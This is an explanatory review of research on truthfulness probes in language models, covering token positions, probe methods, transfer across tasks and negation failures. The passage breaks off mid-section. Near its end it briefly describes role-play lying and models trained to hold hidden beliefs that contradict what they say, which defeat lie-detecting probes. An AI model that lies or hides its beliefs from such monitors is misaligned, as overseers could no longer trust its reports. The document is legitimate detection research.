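# Truthfulness signals at the answer tokens of language models, and how far they transfer between tasks

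## What a truthfulness probe measures and why the token position matters

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to score whether a statement is true or whether an answer the model has written is correct. Researchers build these probes because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which makes errors hard to spot from the text alone. If the internal numbers differ between right and wrong answers, a probe can flag a likely error without a search engine or a second model. The method needs access to those numbers, so it is largely limited to models with public weights.

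Researchers disagree about where in a response the truthfulness signal appears, and about whether a probe trained on trivia questions has learned something general about truth or something specific to trivia. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which activations the probe reads, which token it reads them at, and which labels it is trained on.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a whole word or part of one. "Hartford" may be a single token for one model and two tokens, "Hart" and "ford", for another. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector at layer $l$ for the token at position $t$ is called an activation, written $h_{l,t}$. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues,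 2025) probes models including Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. A twelve-token response from this model has 336 activations, and a probe typically uses one of them.

Each layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the standard account. Attention moves information between positions: it updates the vector at one token with a weighted mix of material from other tokens. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and often does the retrieving of facts. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the new vector is the old one plus both outputs:

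$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

Each layer adds to a running total, so what an early layer writes can persist into later ones. Any information the vector at one token holds about the rest of the text must have arrived through attention.

### What the end of the question can and cannot hold

These models use causal attention, which means the computation at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. This matters a good deal for probing.

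The end-of-question token is the last token of the prompt, so the model processes it before generating any of the answer. Its activation can draw on the whole question, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes it as the state from which the model produces the next token. But the activation is the same whichever answer follows. If a model is asked "What is the capital of Connecticut?" twice and random sampling leads it to answer "Hartford" the first time and "New Haven" the second, a probe that reads only this activation must give both answers the same score, although only "Hartford" is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to error detectors that read only the prompt.

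This position can hold only a forecast of whether the model tends to get this kind of question right. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the question determines the answer, so a probe at the end of the question could in principle rank a whole dataset of answers well. But when one question gets several different answers, the probe gives them all the same score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this problem by using a label that depends on the question and the model, not on any particular answer. They collect six answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled, and train a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether any of the six is correct.

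### The linear probe and its score

Most truthfulness probes are linear. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$z = w \cdot h_{l,t} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If an activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), and the probe had weights (1.5, 1) and a constant of 0, the sum $z$ would be 2 and the score $p$ would be 0.88. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

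To find the weights, Azizian and colleagues store the activation for each training example with a label $y$, which is +1 for true or correct and −1 for false or wrong. They then choose the weights that minimize the average of $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$. For the example above, with $z = 2$, this loss is 0.13 if the label is +1 and 2.13 if it is −1, so a confident mistake adds much more to the average than a confident correct prediction. They also add a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in its training set. Training the probe does not change the language model.

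The weight vector $w$ is also a direction in activation space, which is what people mean by a truth direction. Moving an activation along $w$ raises the score, and moving it at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. A simpler way to get a truth direction is to subtract the mean activation of the false examples from the mean activation of the true ones. This mean difference often points in a different direction from the trained $w$, because training also takes into account how widely the examples spread within each class.

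A score of 0.88 should not be read as a probability of 88% without further checks. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 but does not make it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain about a statement, or only that the probe is bad at distinguishing the model's internal states.

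Partly for this reason, researchers usually judge a probe by how it ranks cases. The common measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the probe ranks five correctly and fails on the pair where the correct answer scores 0.4 and the wrong one scores 0.5. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

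AUC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83. It also doesn't set the cut-off between "accept" and "flag". In the example, a cut-off of 0.45 accepts one wrong answer and flags one correct answer. A probe can therefore have a high AUC on a new set of questions and still misclassify many of the answers at the cut-off that suited the old set.

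### Statement truth and answer correctness

The labels in such an experiment can stand for either of two things, and the literature often uses the word "truthfulness" for both.

A probe for statement truth has to separate true sentences from false ones. The researchers supply the sentences, and the model reads them without writing anything. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, use the true sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia".

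Answer correctness concerns text that the model itself produced. Orgad and colleagues ask a model the question about Connecticut, let it respond freely, and compare the response with the accepted answer, "Hartford". For most of their datasets, a response counts as correct if it contains the accepted answer before any incorrect alternative. Azizian and colleagues instead have another language model judge whether the response matches the accepted answer. Either way, the dataset is specific to one model, because another model would get different questions wrong.

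A researcher can make a false sentence by swapping in a random country, and the model might be very unlikely to generate the result, whereas a model's own wrong answer was probable enough for it to generate. So a probe that separates supplied true and false sentences may be responding partly to how expected the words are, and that cue will be weaker among answers the model generated. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether probes transfer from supplied sentences to generated answers by training them on short factual statements and using them to filter answers sampled from a model.

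Both kinds of label also share the weakness that they reflect facts about the world, which the model may have no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. If the model's training data contained nothing about Bissau, though, there is no reason to expect its activations to mark the sentence as false, and labeling it "false" gives the probe a training example with no signal to learn from.

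### The positions in a response

Orgad and colleagues' running example is the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", which is enough to illustrate the positions that researchers probe. The table assumes a model that splits "Hartford" into two tokens and ends its response with a full stop and a special end marker.

| Position | Token in the example | Text the activation can draw on |
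|---|---|---|
| Subject token | "Connecticut" in the question | The question up to that word |
| End-of-question token | "?" | The whole question, none of the response |
| Token before the answer | "is" | The question and the lead-in to the answer |
| First exact answer token | "Hart" | The above and the start of the answer |
| Last exact answer token | "ford" | The above and the complete answer |
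| Post-answer token | "," | The complete answer and the comma |
| Token before the last | The final full stop | The response up to its last visible character |
| Last generated token | The end marker | The entire response |

Exact answer tokens are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct. For example, replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" makes the response wrong, while replacing "iconic" with "old" leaves it correct. When the answer is a single token, the first and last exact answer tokens are the same. If a chat model's prompt ends with a formatting marker after the question mark, that marker is the end-of-question token.

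The earliest position in the table, the subject, serves a different purpose from the others. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) probes the activations of the subject to predict how well a model will answer common questions about it. At "is", the model has processed the lead-in and is about to produce the answer. Its activation there helps determine the probabilities for the next token, including "Hart", but cannot reflect which token is then picked. The activations can reflect the written answer only from "Hart" onwards, and the complete answer only from "ford" onwards.

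Orgad and colleagues found the truthfulness signal strongest at the exact answer tokens. Causal attention allows information from everything earlier to reach the last generated token, but the model still has to carry it there, and finishing a long response does not obviously require a record of whether a name twenty words back was right. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad similarly criticize statement probes, most of which read the final token, often a full stop. They argue that in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words up to "in" cannot yet be true or false, and the signal should appear at "Latvia". When they applied last-token probes to the earlier words of such sentences, the probes returned confident scores for "the", "city" and "of". A linear probe returns a score for any vector, so a confident score at some position is not evidence that the position contains information about truth.

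### Decodable and used

If a probe reaches a high AUC on new questions of the same kind, the activations contain information that correlates with correctness, but the model may not use this information when it writes.

Barez and colleagues list several reasons a probe can succeed even when the model does not use the information the probe was trained to find. The probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the label. For example, if a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe that detects the topic of the question will appear to detect errors. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, and Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises the same concern, that complex probes may infer features the network does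 not use. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the same activations with random labels and see how much accuracy it loses. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak or may be reading the wrong token.

An error detector can live with all this, provided that the correlation holds wherever people use it. Claims about how a model works need an intervention on the activations. Three kinds recur in this literature:

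- Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and tests whether the copied part is enough to carry a behaviour across.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, and tests whether a push along a given direction changes the output.
- Ablation removes information, for instance by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, and tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

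An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for steering it. In three models, they built a series of directions ranging from one tuned to separate the classes to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector, holding constant the disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness they used supplied answers labelled true or false, so the truth measured is statement truth. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best as probes. Their statistical explanation is that a good probe tilts away from the mean difference to discount variation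 unrelated to the label, and that the tilted direction separates the classes better but is not the one in which a push changes the model's output most.

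## Classifiers trained on true and false statements, 2022 to 2024

The first truthfulness probes measured whether a statement was true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that such probes should work because a language model learns to predict what comes next, which depends on whether the last sentence was true. For example, a text is more likely to mention an old misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth", and more likely to move on to the other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun".

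Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed a truth direction forming in a one-layer toy model. They trained it on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Over a longer period, it came to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Larger models may also form truth directions in other ways.

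### Training on some topics and testing on another

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They used tables to write the sentences for the first five topics. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the number with one from another row gave the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either checker questioned.

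Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe. It reads the activation from one layer of the language model at the end of the sentence. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning which claims about a topic such as companies tend to be true. They did this for two 32-layer models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2 7B.

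In a separate test, they used sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. They gave the model a true statement, let it write the next sentence by greedy decoding, and discarded anything that made no factual claim. Three people checked the remaining 245 sentences on the web and judged 48.6% true. They trained the classifier for this test on all six topics but on none of the model's own sentences.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b, held-out topic (accuracy) | LLaMA-2 7B, held-out topic (accuracy) | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences (accuracy) | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences (AUC) |
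|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% | 55.7% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% | 61.3% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 0.76 |
| Last | 64.5% | 71.1% | 61.9% | 0.76 |

On held-out topics the classifier did much better than the alternatives. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%, so the labels are not easy to predict from the wording of the sentences. OPT-6.7b also scored about 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the training labels, the network's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so it was not flexible enough to memorize arbitrary labels.

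Accuracy differed widely between topics. At the middle layer of LLaMA-2 7B, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training data contained more about cities than about elements. They did not test this, but it fits the fact that a model can't mark a sentence as false if it has no information about it.

They also compared the classifier with the probability that OPT-6.7b assigns to a sentence. That probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. The model gives the short, false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

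Results on the model's own sentences were weaker. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier called about 70% of them true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, about 0.88 for layer 28. Accuracy on the rest rose from 63.6% to 71.3%, so the original cut-off was part of the problem. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter. The best layer moved from 20 to 28, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for this.

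This was an early sign that a probe trained on supplied statements can also work on text a model has written, but the evidence comes from 245 sentences by one fairly weak model. The experiment also did not quite test answer correctness, because the model had not been asked a question.

### Finding a direction without labels

A few months earlier, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had proposed a way to find a truth direction without using true/false labels. They were worried about future cases in which people can't supply reliable labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

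CCS takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions. Since their activations differ simply because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes the average of

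$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. That term alone would be zero if the probe gave 0.5 for every statement, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two outputs of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

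Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This suggested that a model's activations could hold a correct answer that its output did not reflect.

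The weakness of CCS is that many features of a text could satisfy the same consistency condition. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says CCS assumes that once the yes/no difference is removed, the most prominent remaining difference within the pairs should be knowledge. Another feature may be the most prominent difference instead.

### The objection from negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran a simple test on both methods. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences were almost all affirmative. Their examples included a couple of negated sentences that the classifier got right, such as "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", but these were false, so a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have got them right.

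Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and confirmed that it did well on held-out topics. They then negated sentences from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If the classifier were detecting the model's representation of truth, its output should have flipped whenever the sentence's truth value did.

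| Test topic and layer | Affirmative sentences | Negated, after training on affirmative sentences only | Negated, after adding negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, last layer | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, last layer | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
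| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Classifiers trained only on affirmative sentences lost between 17 and 45 percentage points on negated ones, with an average loss of 35. The classifiers in the last column were trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on negated sentences from the other topic, but they still lost 20 points on average.

Five of the six figures in the middle column are below 50%. A classifier that had learned nothing relevant to negated sentences would score about 50%, so a score of 37% means it is systematically wrong about them. The classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. One possibility is whether the things named in the sentence are related, as the earth and the sun are in both versions above.

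CCS did no better on these sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann report in the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), that neural-network probes trained with the CCS loss learned to tell which sentence of a pair contained the negation. Linear probes could not do that, but they found directions with a low loss and no correlation with truth.

They argue on conceptual grounds that better training data would not remove the underlying problem. A probe trained on labels can use any feature that matches those labels. In a set of simple factual sentences, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify, so a probe that tracked either of those properties would score as well as one that tracked truth. Adding negated sentences rules out one wrong feature but not these two, because "Paris is not in Japan" is also commonly believed.

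CCS avoids labels, but its training doesn't reward a probe for matching the model's actual confidence. If a model's internal confidence in a statement is 0.7, a probe that outputs 0.7 for the statement and 0.3 for its negation has a loss of 0.09, while one that outputs 1 and 0 has a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a scoring rule that did reward accurate probabilities would need the true answers, and therefore labels.

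Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe reads a model's beliefs only if it finds an internal state that tracks truth and also guides what the model does. High accuracy on labelled sentences is at most evidence that the state tracks truth. They reject several recent arguments that models can't have beliefs, and they do not claim that models lack such states. They allow that an ordinary probe might still find a model's representation of truth if that representation is very prominent, and they regard this as a question for experiments.

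### Which tokens carry the truth value

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied that question in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They chose sentences whose truth or falsehood the models had very likely learned, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", Spanish-to-English translations, and comparisons like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They paired several of these sets with opposites, negating the city and translation statements and replacing "larger than" with "smaller than". They also joined city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three messier collections from earlier work for testing.

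Before training any probes, they used patching to find where in the sentence to look. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

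Three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the city's name, where the copied activations in effect make the rest of the model process the sentence as one about Toronto. The second was at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. The third was between them, at "Canada" and the full stop after it. Both prompts have the same text at these two positions, so the copied activations can differ only in what the model has computed from the earlier text. Marks and Tegmark inferred that these activations store whether the statement is true.

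The model represents the truth value at both the last token of the claim and the full stop that closes it. If the model had written the example sentence as an answer to a question, "Canada" would be the last exact answer token and the full stop would be the post-answer token. For their probes on the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark used the activations at the full stop in layer 15.

A full stop can carry information about whether a geographical statement is true because the model can use attention to copy the result of a finished clause to any later token. The full stop is the first token that shows the clause has finished. Before it, "The city of Chicago is in Canada" might continue "according to an old map". The full stop also has little meaning of its own to obscure the copied result. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the last word instead, the main differences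 were sometimes between the words themselves. For example, sentences ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

Models vary in how strongly they store this summary at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark saw it in both smaller models, but in the largest one they saw it for cities and not for translations. Levinstein and Herrmann had found little difference between the full stop and the word before it in preliminary tests. The patching prompt also requires a verdict on truth, which may make the model more likely to store one. The later probing experiments used bare statements, so their results don't depend on that prompt.

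### Transfer between kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark next trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on the others. Probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons scored over 95% on Spanish translations in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The two tasks share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so transfer between them is better evidence for a general truth signal than transfer between topics that share a sentence template.

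Classifiers transferred better when they were trained on statements and their opposites. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly with other negated statements, as one would expect. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, although most of the test sets contain no comparisons. Marks and Tegmark attribute the improvement to the second set cancelling out features that correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other.

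Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting how probable the text was rather than whether it was true. For the city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. For the negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still rates "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". They trained another probe on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. It did well on sets where truth and probability are positively correlated, but worse than chance where they are negatively correlated, so text probability alone cannot explain why the other probes transfer.

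To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added or subtracted a truth direction at the last word and the full stop of a translation statement, then asked the model for a verdict as before. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between true and false statements from the cities and negated cities datasets scored 0.85 for turning false into true. The direction from an ordinary trained linear probe scored 0.33, even though both directions classified translations about equally well.

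This was causal evidence, which the earlier probing work had lacked. But the direction taken from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same test, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among translation statements, so this test set is poorly suited to distinguishing them. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged that their simple, uncontroversial sentences could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", which leaves that part of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument unanswered. They set aside correct question answering as a different subject.

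### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark had shown that training on both affirmative and negated sentences helps, but this left two possibilities. A model might have one truth direction that covers both kinds, or a separate direction for each. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that both kinds of sentence share a two-dimensional subspace (a plane within the activation space). One direction in it, $t_G$, points from false to true in every case. The other, $t_P$, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate the activation of sentence $j$ in dataset $i$ as

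$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean activation of dataset $i$, and affirmative and negated sentences on the same topic count as separate datasets. The label $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The polarity $p_i$, which is unrelated to the probabilities above, is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. With the labels known, ordinary least squares gives the two directions that best fit the data.

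The sentence "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true and affirmative, so $\tau = +1$ and $p = +1$, and the formula places it at $\mu + t_G + t_P$. "The city of Bhopal is not in India" is false and negated, so $\tau = -1$ and $p = -1$. Their product is +1, so the formula places the sentence at $\mu' - t_G + t_P$, where $\mu'$ is the mean for negated city sentences. Negating the sentence reverses the sign of the $t_G$ term but not of the $t_P$ term.

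For example, suppose that $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 1.2). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds the direction that separates the true ones from the false ones, which is $t_G + t_P$, or (1, 1.2). The table gives each sentence's score after subtracting the dataset mean.

| Sentence | True? | Position relative to the mean | Score along $t_G$ | Score along $t_G + t_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
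| Bhopal is in India | Yes | (1, 1.2) | 1 | 2.44 |
| Bhopal is in Peru | No | (−1, −1.2) | −1 | −2.44 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru | Yes | (1, −1.2) | 1 | −0.44 |
| Bhopal is not in India | No | (−1, 1.2) | −1 | 0.44 |

The affirmative-only probe labels the first two sentences correctly and reverses the labels of the last two. This reproduces Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance results, but only qualitatively, and their classifiers were not linear. In this example, $t_P$ indicates whether the sentence names the right country, regardless of how "not" changes the sentence's truth. This matches Marks and Tegmark's earlier suggestion of a feature for "close association" between the words.

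The result depends on which direction is longer. A true negated sentence sits at $t_G - t_P$ from its mean, and its score on the affirmative-only probe is

$$(t_G - t_P) \cdot (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. If the two are equally long, it can't separate them, and if $t_G$ is longer, it ranks them correctly. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were perpendicular, and in still later layers they lined up. This is also consistent with a 2026 finding that the two-dimensional subspace belongs to a transitional layer.

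Bürger and colleagues tested the idea mainly on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using activations at the final token of each statement, and found similar structure in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families. The direction $t_G$ separated true from false sentences, both affirmative and negated, with an AUC of 0.98. Along $t_P$, the AUC was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. Adding German translations and sentences joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of comparable size.

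They then built a classifier from $t_G$ plus a correction for polarity. On held-out topics it reached 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary linear probe trained on the same balanced mix of affirmative and negated sentences. Training on both kinds of sentence across many topics therefore fixes much of the negation failure. Levinstein and Herrmann had added negations from only one topic. They also probed three layers near the end of a 60-layer model, where the signal may be weaker, since Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy on LLaMA-2 had also fallen towards the output.

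Two results from these experiments show limits to how general the truth direction is. After Bürger and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it did not work on other topics. So there are topic-specific signals alongside the shared one, and a probe trained on a single topic can use them. The classifier's cut-off also transferred poorly. True and false held-out city statements separated perfectly along $t_G$, but the classifier misjudged about 200 of them, all false statements that it labelled true.

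The new classifier from Bürger and colleagues did especially well at detecting lies in role-play scenarios. In one scenario given to LLaMA3-8B, an estate agent knows that a house has termites and badly needs to sell it. The researchers sorted the model's replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Their classifier labelled 93.8% of these correctly, compared with 79% for the ordinary linear probe, although both were trained only on simple factual statements. The prompts state the relevant fact, so a lie contradicts information the model was given, unlike a wrong answer to a trivia question.

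Later tests of lie detection have been less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, tested eight earlier probes on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models, and Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

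## First probes on the model's own answers, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and mid-2024, several groups turned from studying statements supplied to a model to studying the model's own answers. They asked a model questions, labeled its answers right or wrong, and tried to predict the labels from the model's internal states. The models they used are now several generations old, and most of the researchers fixed in advance which token to read.

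Mielke, Szlam and colleagues had already tried the idea in 2020, in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They tested the chatbot BlenderBot on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. It answered about 5% correctly, and only 14% of its confidently worded answers were correct. A predictor trained on the chatbot's internal representations matched the correctness of its answers much better than its wording did. The predictor also seemed to work well from the question alone, so it was unclear how much it had learned about the answers.

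### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested two abilities separately in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They asked whether a model can judge if a particular answer is correct, and whether it can predict, before answering, if it will get a question right.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "(A)" when a new prompt shows it a question and its own answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". It uses only output probabilities, so it isn't a probe, but it does take the whole answer into account.

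When the largest model assigned one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and written-out mathematics. Models of every size judged answers more accurately when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own wrong answers are harder to judge because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers.

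P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is predicted from the question alone. The researchers added an extra output to the model and read it at the end-of-question token. To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know". For testing, a question counted as known if more than half the sampled answers were correct.

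One version was trained only on TriviaQA. A second was also trained on arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Test task | AUC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
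| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-only version ranked questions better than chance on every other task, but on three of the four it did much worse than on trivia. Arithmetic was the exception, perhaps because the problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, so their difficulty was easy to see. Training on more tasks helped even on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on.

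The scores transferred less well than the rankings. On LAMBADA, the trivia-only version gave low scores to nearly everything. Its average squared error was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's score therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the differences were only about six percentage points.

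P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, even though the training questions had come without articles.

In this experiment, Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the new output. The results therefore show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but they don't show that a probe could have read that prediction from the original activations.

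In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on its last-layer activations at the end-of-question token. An answer counted as correct if it contained the accepted one. For Falcon 40B answering questions about people's birthplaces, the AUC was 0.76 with activations from the fully connected part of the layer (the MLP) and 0.81 with self-attention scores. The output probabilities for the first answer token did only slightly worse, so much of this early signal was also visible in the model's output.

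*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) also probes the last prompt token, here to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Studies in 2025 and 2026 re-examined how much a probe improves when it reads the answer tokens instead of the last prompt token.

### Labels for every token

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) probed the model's response token by token. LLaMA-2 13B worked from a source in each task, summarizing news articles, writing conversational replies based on a given sentence, and describing restaurants from lists of attributes. The labels marked whether the source supported the text, so a true claim that the source didn't support counted as an error.

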